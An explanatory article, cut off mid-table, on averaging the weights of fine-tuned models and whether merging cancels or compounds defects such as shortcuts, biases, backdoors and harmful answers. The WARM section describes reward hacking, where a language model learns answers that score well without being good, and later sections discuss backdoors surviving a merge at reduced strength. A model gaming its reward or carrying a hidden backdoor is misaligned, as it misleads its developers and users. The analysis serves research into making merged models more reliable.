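# Does averaging fine-tuned models cancel their defects or compound them?

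## Fine-tuned models and what it means to average their weights

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. The simplest form is weight averaging, in which each weight of the new model is the mean of the corresponding weights in the originals. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single network, so developers use merging to pool the work of separate teams, and hobbyists use it to combine downloaded models into new ones. But each original has flaws as well as skills, and researchers disagree about whether averaging cancels those flaws or makes them worse.

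### Weights, base models and task vectors

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear steps in between. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large language model has billions of them. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. Developers first train the network on a very large, general collection of text or images, which produces a pretrained network called the base model. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more selective dataset, such as mathematics problems or examples of refusing dangerous requests. Many people can fine-tune the same base model in different ways, and the fine-tuned models combined in a merge are called its constituents.

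Fine-tuning can also give a model defects, meaning unwanted behaviour. The model may learn a shortcut, such as judging that one sentence follows from another because they share words. It may also acquire a bias, a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular trigger), or a broad misalignment that shows up far outside the subject of the training data. A defect is shared if several constituent models have it, even if they learned it from different data, and unshared if only one does.

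To follow a defect through a merge, it helps to separate what fine-tuning changed from what was there before. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave that change a name, the task vector. If θ₀ stands for the full list of the base model's weights and θ₁ for the same list after fine-tuning, then the task vector is

τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀

The vector τ₁ holds one number per weight, which records how far fine-tuning moved that weight and in which direction. Adding τ₁ to the base gives back the fine-tuned model. Multiplying τ₁ by a number called the merge coefficient before adding it gives a weaker or stronger version of the change.

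The coefficient can be negative. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. So at least some unwanted behaviours correspond to a direction in the model's weights, and subtracting that direction reduces them.

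For n constituents, the weight average is

average = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n = θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ) / n

The right-hand form holds because every averaged model started from the same θ₀. Averaging therefore leaves the base intact and adds each task vector at 1/n of its strength, which is half for two models and a tenth for ten.

Many fine-tuned models do not come with a complete new set of weights. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the base model and trained only a small addition to it. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, they trained a matrix B with d rows and r columns and a matrix A with r rows and k columns, where r is much smaller than d or k, and used W₀ + BA in place of W₀. These additions make up a LoRA adapter. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this reduced the file stored for each task from about 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The product BA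 is that matrix's part of the task vector, so the averaging formula still applies to the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. Averaging the Bs and the As separately and then multiplying gives a different result, because it introduces the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which were never trained.

### Why the average of two networks can work at all

Averaging the weights of two working networks is not guaranteed to produce a working network. For example, a simple network might have two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input x by its own weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network's output is the sum of the two units. It computes the absolute value of x with weights 1 and −1, and also with weights −1 and 1, since that only swaps the units. But averaging these two versions makes both weights 0, so the output is 0 for every input.

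Networks that start from different random weights also have this problem. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ ways to reorder the hidden units of a small three-layer network without changing what it computes, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Nothing makes two separate training runs settle on the same order. Starting from a shared base largely removes the mismatch. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that pretraining has already given each unit its role, and fine-tuning tends to keep the units matched across models.

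The usual test of whether two networks are compatible comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019). It measures the error of networks along the straight line between the two sets of weights, W₁ and W₂. Each point on the line is a network with weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, where α runs from 0 to 1, and the average is the midpoint. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two ends. If it is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

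Frankle and colleagues applied the test to image classifiers. They made two copies of a network, trained each on the same data with different random ordering and distortion of the images, and measured the error along the line between the trained copies. When they copied the network before any training, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing in every network but the smallest. When they trained the network for a while before copying it, the barrier disappeared. ResNet-20 had to complete 3% of its training before copying, and ResNet-50 about 20%.

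The failed copies started from identical weights, so their units were in the same order. A shared starting point is evidently not enough, and the network must also have trained far enough for its later course to be settled. A pretrained base should be well past that stage, and Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang found this to be true in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020). They fine-tuned pairs of image models from the same pretrained weights, on images ranging from chest X-rays to sketches, and saw no barrier between them. Pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers, even when both models started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned pairs also stayed closer together in weight space, with a final distance of 193 on one set of photographs, compared with 815 for the pairs trained from scratch.

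Distance matters because it limits how much harm averaging can do. For two models, Song and Zheng give the bound

loss of the average − mean loss of the two models ≤ (β / 8) × (distance between them)²

where β is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves. Four times the distance allows up to sixteen times the damage. This is a ceiling and not a forecast, and for a real network nobody knows β with much precision.

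Separately trained models can sometimes be averaged. Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one ResNet to match those of another and brought the barrier between them to zero on a small image dataset. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) applies a similar approach to transformers, the design behind current language models, which can be rearranged in more ways than by swapping units. The barriers were near zero at 160 million weights and small in models with billions. Unit order may not fully explain the barriers, though. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that the plain average of separately trained networks improves steadily as the networks get wider, until it performs as well as the originals without any reordering.

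Even when two models share a base, the loss can rise along the line between their weights. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared text classifiers fine-tuned from BERT on the same data. Only the random seed differed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Some pairs still had large barriers between them. The models fell into clusters that corresponded to different shortcuts. In the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, one cluster relied on shared words regardless of order, while the other relied on shared pieces of grammar. Averaging may therefore work poorly for models with different shortcuts, which are the models someone would want to average to remove those shortcuts.

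Long fine-tuning pushes models apart too. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained LoRA adapters on Qwen 3.5 models for up to five times as long as was best for each adapter alone. The average barrier between pairs grew throughout but stayed below 0.35, which they call moderate. Yet the accuracy of the plain average had dropped by 14 to 23 percentage points at the longest setting, so a moderate barrier is only weak evidence that a merge will perform well.

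### Repeat runs and specialists

People merge models for two different purposes, and much of the confusion about defects comes from applying results obtained for one purpose to the other.

One reason to average fine-tuned models is to get a better model for a single task from several training runs. In *lo-fi*, Wortsman, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an image classifier on four machines. Instead of having the machines communicate constantly, as is usual, they let each fine-tune its own model and averaged the four models once at the end. The averaged model scored 86.00% on ImageNet, against 85.96% for the usual method and 85.66% for the individual models. Model soups serve the same purpose by averaging runs with different training settings.

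The other reason is to combine specialists. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned an image model separately on eight tasks, including reading house numbers and recognising traffic signs, then added the task vectors, scaled by a coefficient chosen on held-out data. Merged pairs kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. They also found that task vectors from different tasks are close to orthogonal, so their overall directions are nearly unrelated. Two orthogonal task vectors can still change an individual weight in opposite directions. For example, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but one increases the second weight and the other decreases it.

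When the models being averaged are repeat runs, they all have the wanted skill. The weight changes behind that skill are largely shared, so they survive the average, while changes peculiar to one run shrink. When the models are specialists, each skill belongs to only one model, as does each unshared defect, so dividing by n weakens both. Success with repeat runs is therefore weak evidence about whether specialists can lose their defects and keep their skills.

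Both practices are common. Crisostomi's *Model Merging* (2026) associates same-task averaging mainly with industry and the merging of specialists mainly with the open-source community. It estimates that merges make up roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Companies also merge specialists. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere built a language model for business with 111 billion weights. Cohere started from one instruction-following model and trained six specialists from it, one each for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents, and answering from retrieved sources. It merged the six, used reinforcement learning to train six new specialists from the result, and merged those.

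Cohere took a weighted average of its specialist models. The shares summed to one, and staff adjusted them by hand and by search. More elaborate methods brought no significant improvement. Raising one specialist's share usually improved the merged model in that specialist's field, but the losses in other fields were much harder to predict. Cohere trained the merged model further before release, partly to repair artefacts of the merging.

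### What can happen to a defect

The simplest case has two fine-tuned models, A and B, and a single weight. Suppose that raising this weight above its base value produces the defect, and that fine-tuning raised it by 0.4 in model A. The effect of averaging on the defect depends on what fine-tuning did to the same weight in model B.

| Fate of the defect | Change in A | Change in B | Average of the changes | Sum of the changes |
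|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Is diluted | +0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Adds up | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 |

In the middle row, averaging dilutes the defect rather than cancelling it. Model B lacks the defect but has no change in the opposite direction, so half of the change remains. In the bottom row, a plain average of two equal changes is the same size as each of them, so the shared defect neither shrinks nor grows. It would grow on this single weight only with a larger merge coefficient, as when adding task vectors instead of averaging them.

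The same table applies if the +0.4 change was useful. The top row then shows a sign conflict, where two constituents move one weight in opposite directions, and the merge cancels a skill. Interference means any such loss caused by the other constituents' changes.

In real networks, behaviour does not change in proportion to a weight, so half of a change may or may not be enough to trigger a backdoor. Weights also interact. Suppose a network outputs the product of two weights, u and v, both 0 in the base model. Fine-tuning raises u to 1 in model A and v to 1 in model B, and both models still output 0. Their average has both weights at one half and outputs one quarter, which neither model did. Averaging can thus produce a defect from two changes that were harmless separately.

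### Three views of averaging

Some expect averaging to help, arguing that fine-tuned models err independently, so the average keeps what they have in common and cancels the mistakes specific to each. Others argue that the models' weight changes interfere with one another, so the merged model does each task worse than the model trained for it. A third view is that the changes do conflict, but that the conflicts can be removed before merging. Methods such as TIES and DARE try to do this by discarding part of each model's weight changes, known as its task vector.

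## The view that averaging cancels independent errors

The case for averaging rests on an old result in statistics. If several people measure the same table and each makes a random mistake, the mean of their measurements is usually closer to the true length than a single measurement, because the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. On this view, each fine-tuning run is a noisy measurement of the model the developers wanted.

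### The arithmetic

Take K models and look at a single number in each of them, such as one weight. Suppose fine-tuning changes that number by s + e₁ in the first model, s + e₂ in the second, and so on. The useful change s is the same in every model. The errors e₁, e₂, … differ from run to run and have a mean of zero, and their variance v is the average of their squares. The average of the K changes is

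s + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K) / K

The useful change keeps its full strength. If the errors are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, Kv. Dividing a quantity by K divides its variance by K², so

variance of the averaged error = Kv / K² = v / K

With four models the variance is 0.25v. The typical size of an error is the square root of its variance, so it falls by half.

This total doesn't show what happens to any one model's error. Averaging four models dilutes each error to a quarter of its size. The four quarter-sized errors could add up to a full one, but their signs are random, so they partly offset each other and come to about half. Errors cancel only in combination with other errors, so a backdoor that only one model carries is diluted but not cancelled.

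Independence is also a strong assumption for models that start from the same base and train on the same data. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two models, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The sum of the errors then has K variances of size v and K(K − 1) covariances of size rv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by K² gives

variance of the averaged error = v (1/K + r(K − 1)/K)

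For four models with r = 0.5, the variance is v(0.25 + 0.375) = 0.625v, two and a half times what it would be if the errors were independent. Adding more models soon adds little, since a hundred of them still leave 0.505v and no number can bring the variance below rv. The formula can also be written as rv + (1 − r)v/K, which shows that averaging shrinks only the part of the error that the models don't share.

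### Bias, variance, covariance and distance

People care about errors in a model's answers, not in its weights, and the answers are not a simple sum of the weights. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) connects weight averaging to errors in the answers by comparing it with ensembling. An ensemble runs all K models on the same input and averages their predictions, so it takes K times as much computation as running one model.

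When the models' weights are close together, averaging the weights gives nearly the same predictions as averaging the models' predictions. Each model's prediction equals the prediction of the weight-averaged model, plus a term proportional to the difference between that model's weights and the average, plus smaller terms that depend on the square of that difference. Differences from an average add up to zero, so the proportional terms cancel when the predictions are averaged, and only the smaller terms remain.

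This let Ramé and colleagues extend the standard formula for ensembles to weight averages. For squared error, averaged over test inputs and over possible training runs, it is

expected error = bias² + variance / K + covariance × (K − 1) / K + a term of order (distance)²

The bias is the gap between the correct answer and the mean prediction of all possible runs. Averaging more models gives a steadier estimate of that mean but does not change it, so K does not appear in this term. If the training data cause the same mistake in every run, the average contains it too.

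The variance measures how much the prediction changes from one run to the next. Ramé and colleagues derived, for a simplified model of very wide networks, that it grows as the test inputs become less like the training inputs. The training data constrain predictions on familiar inputs, so the runs differ more on unfamiliar ones, and averaging should help most there.

The covariance measures how much two runs' predictions deviate from the mean prediction together. It equals r times the variance, so the two middle terms reproduce the formula for correlated errors. If all the runs make identical predictions, the covariance equals the variance and averaging does not reduce the error.

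The last term, which depends on the greatest distance between any model's weights and the average, limits how far the comparison with an ensemble can be trusted. Reducing the covariance term tends to increase this one, because models have to behave differently for their errors to offset each other, but models trained in very different ways usually end up far apart. Ramé and colleagues compromised by starting every run from the same pretrained weights and varying the learning rate and similar settings only mildly.

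They tested this on pictures of household and office objects, training on clip art, product images and photographs and testing on artworks. For each pair of models, they divided the number of mistakes that only one model made by the number that both made. The higher this ratio, the more the average improved on its members. As the number of models grew towards 60, averages of separate runs also began to outperform averages of snapshots from a single run. But when the runs used extreme settings or started from different final layers, the average could be worse than its members. Across five image collections whose test pictures differed in kind from the training pictures, the average of 60 runs scored 68.0%, compared with 65.6% for the usual practice of keeping the best run.

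The same researchers found a case where averaging failed. ColoredMNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which colour strongly predicts the right label. In the hardest test this link is reversed, so a model that relies on colour is wrong about nine times in ten. The usual single model scored 10.3% on that test, and the average of 20 runs scored 10.6%. Over all three versions of the test, the averaged model did slightly worse than the single model, scoring 50.8% against 51.7%. Every run had learned to rely on colour, so the errors were in the same direction and counted as bias.

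The runs were not quite identical, however. When Ramé and colleagues chose a model using data from the reversed test, the best single run reached 21.5%, while the average of all the runs stayed at 10.6%. Averaging this partly sounder run with the others removed its advantage.

### Model soups

The best-known evidence for averaging is in *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version that scores best on held-out validation data, and discard the rest. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the versions instead, in two main ways. A uniform soup is the plain average of all of them. For a greedy soup, they ranked the models by validation accuracy, started with the best, and tried adding each of the others in turn, keeping it only if the average's validation accuracy did not fall. A greedy soup therefore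 cannot score below the best single model on the validation data, though it could on new data.

In the main experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures, 72 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each run used a randomly chosen learning rate, training length and other settings. They tested the resulting models on ImageNet and on five related datasets that include sketches, artistic renderings and objects in odd positions.

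| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy on the five other sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |

The two best single models were half a point apart on ImageNet and four points apart on the unfamiliar images. Runs that score about the same on familiar data can thus differ much more on unfamiliar data, which is also where averaging helped most. The uniform soup scored 0.4 points below the best single model on ImageNet but 3.6 points above it on the other sets, roughly as the variance term would predict.

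The drop in ImageNet accuracy came from including poor runs, especially those with high learning rates, which could be separated from the others by a barrier of higher error. The greedy soup left these runs out and kept only five models. On ViT-G, a larger image model, the greedy procedure kept 14 of 58 models and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, then a record, compared with 90.72% for the single model with the best validation score.

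The gains on text were smaller. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and T5, 32 times on each of four classification tasks, and the greedy soup improved on the best single model by 0 to 0.8 points. Soups, unlike ensembles, were also no better than single models at matching confidence to accuracy.

Greedy soups are weaker evidence for cancellation than uniform ones, because part of their gain comes from leaving bad models out. The selection can also let in a defective model if the defect doesn't lower accuracy on the validation data.

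### How two wrong models can average to a right one

An average of two models can be right where both models are wrong. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) averaged CLIP with a version of itself fine-tuned on ImageNet, which amounts to adding the task vector with a merge coefficient of one half. On the same kinds of unfamiliar images, the original model scored 58.1%, the fine-tuned model 53.8%, and the average 63.0%. A substantial part of the average's correct answers were on images that both other models got wrong.

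Their explanation uses three kinds of animal. In the training pictures, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. Two models both learn the animals' shapes, but one also relies on the background and the other on the fur. Now show them a brown dog on grass. Their scores for dog, cow and camel are

- background model: 0.4, 0.6, 0, so it answers "cow"
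- fur model: 0.4, 0, 0.6, so it answers "camel"
- average: 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, so it answers "dog"

Both models have the same correct evidence, so averaging preserves its strength. Their false evidence supports different wrong answers, so averaging halves each false score, bringing it below the correct one. Averaging dilutes the shortcuts here rather than cancelling them, which is enough because a classifier reports only its highest score.

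Lin and colleagues also calculated how much this could help in an idealised case with three classes. Each model learns two reliable features and three shortcuts, and the models share none of them. Let p be the probability that a shortcut loses its link to the right answer and points to a class at random. A single model fails when all three of its shortcuts point to the same wrong class, so its error rate is p³/9. The combination fails only when at least five of the six shortcuts point to the same wrong class, and some of those cases are ties. Its error rate is 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729. For p = 0.9, combining the models lowers the error rate from 8.1% to 2.7%.

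To test the idea, they made images of digits with 32 colour patches, each of which predicted the digit reliably in training but unreliably in testing. In the mildest test, two separately trained networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their predictions gave 78.6%. Averaging helped little on ColoredMNIST, where there was only one colour to learn and both networks learned it. Because the experiment averaged predictions rather than weights, it supports the argument about different shortcuts more directly than it supports averaging weights.

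The models also need to be about equally confident. Fine-tuned CLIP was overconfident on unfamiliar images, which pulled the average towards its mistakes. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it again with methods that limit confidence, the average's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.9%. On two of the five sets, averaging must also have lost some answers that the better model had right, because the number of images it got right when both models were wrong was larger than its net gain over the better model.

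### Why weight averaging may favour what every run learned

Weight averaging has so far looked like a way to approximate an ensemble with less compute, but it may also filter out rare features more strongly than an ensemble does. In Lin and colleagues' theoretical model, a feature learned by both networks counts twice as much as an unshared one when predictions are averaged, and four times as much when weights are. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, extended the argument to many runs and applied it to reward models.

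A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high scores. After long training, the language model often produces answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. WARM fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different data orders and slightly different settings, and averages their weights into a single reward model that scores the answers.

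The theory describes a two-layer network. The first layer detects features, such as whether a summary mentions the main event, and the second sets how much each feature adds to the score. A feature's influence is the product of its weights in the two layers. Suppose both weights are 1 in a run that learned the feature and 0 in a run that did not, and that a share p of the runs learned it.

If a fraction p of the runs learned a feature, averaging their predictions gives the feature an influence of p. Averaging their weights gives it a weight of p in each of the two layers, so its influence is p × p = p². With ten runs, a feature that all of them learned keeps an influence of 1 either way, but a feature that only one learned keeps 0.1 in the ensemble and 0.01 in the weight average. With L layers, the influence in the weight average would be p^L.

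If real networks behaved like this, an unshared defect would nearly disappear from an average of ten models, and so would an unshared skill. But the theory assumes that a feature starts at zero in both layers, and fine-tuning usually adjusts layers that already carry a signal. Suppose both weights are 1 in the base model and one run in ten raises them to 1.1, which raises their product by 0.21. In the average, both weights are 1.01 and the product rises by about 0.02. That is close to a tenth of 0.21, rather than the hundredth that would remain if both weights had started at zero. Averaging should therefore strongly filter unshared features that fine-tuning builds from scratch, but have much less effect on small adjustments to existing ones.

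To test the prediction, Ramé and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of summaries, each labelled with the better of the two, after swapping 25% of the labels. They then compared the weight average of two reward models with the ensemble of the same two. The weight average agreed with the false labels less often, so it had memorised fewer of them. It was slightly worse than the ensemble on the correctly labelled training examples, about equal or better on new examples of the same kind, and better on summaries written by other models. The gaps were only a few percentage points, but they followed the predicted order.

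Randomly swapped labels are a favourable test for averaging, because each run memorises them differently. Labellers with a consistent habit would mislead every run in the same way. Ramé and colleagues expected a preference for long summaries to remain after averaging if all the reward models shared it.

A language model trained against the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against the best single reward model. The same large language model labelled the training data and judged these comparisons, so the result shows closer agreement with that labeller but does not directly measure what people prefer. Averaging ten reward models delayed reward hacking further but did not improve the best result.

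### Repeated runs of language models in 2025 and 2026

Most of these findings date from 2022 to 2024 and concern image classifiers or small reward models. Researchers have since averaged repeated runs of many kinds of language model, and the gains have ranged from almost nothing to more than five percentage points.

In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest gains from averaging. They built a mathematics model with one billion weights, continued training it in three parallel runs on about 6 billion tokens of high-quality text, with different data orders and learning rates, and averaged the resulting models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the three models scored 73.0%, 74.6% and 71.6% when prompted to reason before answering, and the averaged model scored 80.2%. Without the reasoning prompt, the averaged model scored 68.4%, only one point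 above the best of the three at 67.4%.

On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the averaged model scored 17 points below the model the three runs started from when both answered without reasoning first. Prignano and colleagues suspect that the worked examples in the prompt suited the test poorly and that the averaged model was more sensitive to the mismatch. They compared the averaged model with the starting model, not with the three runs, so the extra training, rather than the averaging, may have caused the drop.

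Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, found almost no gain in a more closely controlled test. They fine-tuned a 421-million-weight text model, which picks answers from a list, four times with different random seeds. The average of the four was 0.3 points more accurate than its members (95% interval −0.6 to +1.3). With a second training recipe, which taught the model to rely on each option's description rather than its name, averages of two runs gained 1.1 points (interval 0.6 to 1.7).

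Khan and colleagues' measurements of the weights help to explain the small gain. They reason that if each run's weight change consists of a common part plus independent noise, the cosine between two runs' changes estimates the common part's share of the squared length. The cosine between runs with different seeds was 0.42, which would make 58% of the squared length noise. Averaging four runs should cut that noise to about a quarter, yet accuracy hardly changed. The noise did affect behaviour, since two runs disagreed on 9.5% of their decisions, but removing it seems to have created about as many mistakes as it fixed.

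Search models show a similarly small effect. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes four fine-tuning runs of a model that sorts search results by relevance, three of them with the same random seed. On one benchmark, the runs averaged 0.640 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the soup scored 0.641. On another, they averaged 0.544, and the soup scored 0.547, higher than any of the four runs. The runs varied by only about 0.001, so averaging had little variance to remove.

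Averaging can help more when the models vary more. *Souper-Model* (2025) compares about 500 trained checkpoints with about 100 "soups", or averages, of randomly chosen checkpoints, on a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly. The single checkpoints scored 49.85% on average and the soups 52.75%, and the standard deviation fell from 4.7 to 3.9 points. Because the checkpoints in each soup were chosen at random, the gain can't be explained by researchers picking better ones. On a different test, though, an equal-weight average of four models did worse than one strong model.

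Comparing two models' weights can be a misleading way to judge whether their errors will be independent, especially with LoRA adapters. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) examines adapters that help a model predict brain activity. The weight changes from two seeds were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, but their effects on the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.934. Each adapter starts from its own random matrix A, which changes little in training, so two adapters can have the same effect with unrelated weights. Averaging the predictions of more seeds brought almost no gain, because only about 6% of the effect was specific to a seed.

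Other sources of randomness can produce more useful differences. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) finds that, in ensembles of language models trained from scratch, changing either the starting weights or the data order gives most of the benefit, though data order helps more. Fine-tuned models can differ in data order and still share their starting weights, which weight averaging needs. The training method also affects whether such runs can be averaged. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) tests pairs of LoRA adapters trained on the same task with different seeds, and finds that a modified training schedule called CoTo keeps performance higher along the line between their weights.

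These studies mostly measure accuracy, but two others examine unwanted behaviour across repeated runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) covers cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. Researchers fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three random seeds. Some biases were consistent across the seeds, while others were strong in one run and almost absent in another. The consistent ones also act as bias in the statistical sense, so averaging should not remove them.

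*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a similar split for harmful answers. Researchers fine-tuned five copies of each model on each dataset, changing only the seed, and every combination of model and dataset became substantially more harmful than its base model. In the most variable case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. The study did not average the models' weights. If averaging followed the formula for independent errors, it would narrow that range but leave the increase that all the runs shared.

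## The view that averaging damages every constituent

On the second view, averaging K specialists weakens each one's skill as much as it weakens the defects that the others don't share, and the other specialists' changes cause further damage.

### Dilution weakens skills too

A simple model shows how much of a skill would survive. Suppose the loss on a specialist's task is quadratic, so that it rises with the square of the distance from the specialist's weights, like the side of a bowl. Suppose also that there is no overlap, meaning that the other K − 1 task vectors only move weights that don't affect this task. The average then lies 1/K of the way from the base model to the specialist, and the remaining distance is 1 − 1/K of the original. Squaring that distance gives the share of the specialist's gain that averaging loses:

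share of the gain kept = 1 − (1 − 1/K)²

Averaging two specialists leaves each with 75% of its gain, averaging four leaves 44%, and averaging eight leaves about 23%. These shares are larger than 1/K, where K is the number of specialists, because the loss is bowl-shaped and the first steps away from the base model lower it the most.

The same formula applies to a defect that only one model has. A model learns a backdoor by lowering its loss on poisoned training examples, and an average of eight models would also keep about 23% of that reduction. A larger merge coefficient would restore the skill and the backdoor at the same rate.

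A model's behaviour need not follow its loss closely. But if averaging removes a defect and leaves a skill intact, that must be because the skill survives more weakening than the defect does.

### Overlap, alignment and shrinkage

The other specialists' changes usually do affect the task. Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, combines all the sources of loss in one expression, the interference functional. Let τ be a specialist's task vector and λ its merge coefficient, and let S be the sum of the other task vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient. The matrix H describes the curvature of the specialist's loss, that is, how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The functional is

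Ω = SᵀHS − 2(1 − λ)τᵀHS + (1 − λ)²τᵀHτ

The first term is the overlap, which measures how far the other models' changes push this model in directions that matter to its task. The second is the signed alignment, which lowers the total when the other changes point the same way as τ and raises it when they point the opposite way. The third is the shrinkage from the previous example. For a quadratic loss, the merged model's loss exceeds the specialist's by exactly Ω/2.

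Suppose two task vectors each have length 1 and a coefficient of one half, and H is the identity matrix, so every direction is equally steep.

| Directions of the two task vectors | Overlap | Alignment | Shrinkage | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Orthogonal | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Opposite | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The base model has Ω = 1 on this scale. Two opposite task vectors average to the base model, so they lose the whole gain. Two orthogonal ones keep half of it. They kept 75% in the earlier example because the second task vector did no harm there, whereas here it removes another quarter of the gain. With K orthogonal task vectors of equal length, the share kept falls to exactly 1/K, or 12.5% for eight.

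When the task vectors are added at full strength, with both coefficients at 1, the factor 1 − λ is zero, so alignment and shrinkage drop out and only the overlap remains. Ω is 1 in all three rows. Identical vectors overshoot the specialist by their full length, opposite ones return the model to the base, and orthogonal ones add an unrelated change of length 1. With three or more models, agreement among the *other* task vectors still matters because it affects the length of S.

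Real losses curve much more sharply in some directions than in others, so the ordinary angle between two task vectors can be a poor guide to the damage from merging them. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 0.1 along the first specialist's task vector and 10 in directions orthogonal to it. Adding a second task vector of length 1 at full strength gives Ω = 0.1 if it points the same way as the first, and Ω = 10 if it is orthogonal. The near-orthogonality that Ilharco and colleagues found between tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that merging is harmless.

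Moayedikia tested the functional on BERT models fine-tuned for four language tasks. The experiment merged five pairs with four methods, at coefficients of 0.5 and 1, each with three random seeds. Calculating the true curvature of such a model takes too much computation, so the experiment used the optimiser's running record of squared gradients instead. The rank correlation between the functional and the actual rise in loss was 0.30. The plain squared distance between the merged model and the constituent had a higher correlation, 0.39. At a fixed coefficient, the functional had no significant correlation with the rise in loss in any seed. Either the substitute for curvature is poor or the quadratic approximation fails for these models, but the experiment doesn't show which.

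The same experiment also counts against the claim that every constituent suffers. At a coefficient of one half, loss fell by 0.01 on average, so the merged models were about as good as the specialists. At a coefficient of 1, it rose by 0.70. In 73 of the 240 comparisons, the merged model had a lower validation loss than the specialist. This can't happen in the quadratic model, which places each specialist at the minimum of its loss. On new data a fine-tuned model is rarely at the minimum, so moving part of the way away from it may reduce the loss.

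### When some tasks collapse

The broadest evidence of damage comes from Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. They fine-tuned eight language models, with between 300 million and 14 billion weights, separately on each of eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They then merged each model's eight fine-tuned versions using five methods: plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE, and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line.

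Loss here is the percentage drop from a specialist's score on its own task to the merged model's score on that task. With plain averaging, the mean loss over the eight tasks ranged from 13.7% to 29.0%, depending on the base model. Task arithmetic and SLERP gave similar results in most cases. DARE was often far worse, with a mean loss of 66.1% on one Llama model.

The mean conceals large differences between tasks. For plain averages of Qwen2.5 models, the results were:

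| Task | Specialist, 14B (%) | Average of eight, 14B (%) | Loss, 14B (%) | Loss, 7B (%) | Loss, 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: sentiment of film reviews | 97.1 | 95.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| MNLI: whether one sentence follows from another | 91.9 | 90.1 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| RTE: the same, with less training data | 93.9 | 88.8 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| CoLA: whether a sentence is grammatical | 88.1 | 81.5 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
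| QNLI: whether a sentence answers a question | 95.9 | 89.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| MRPC: whether two news sentences mean the same | 90.4 | 78.2 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| QQP: whether two questions are duplicates | 88.7 | 62.4 | 29.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
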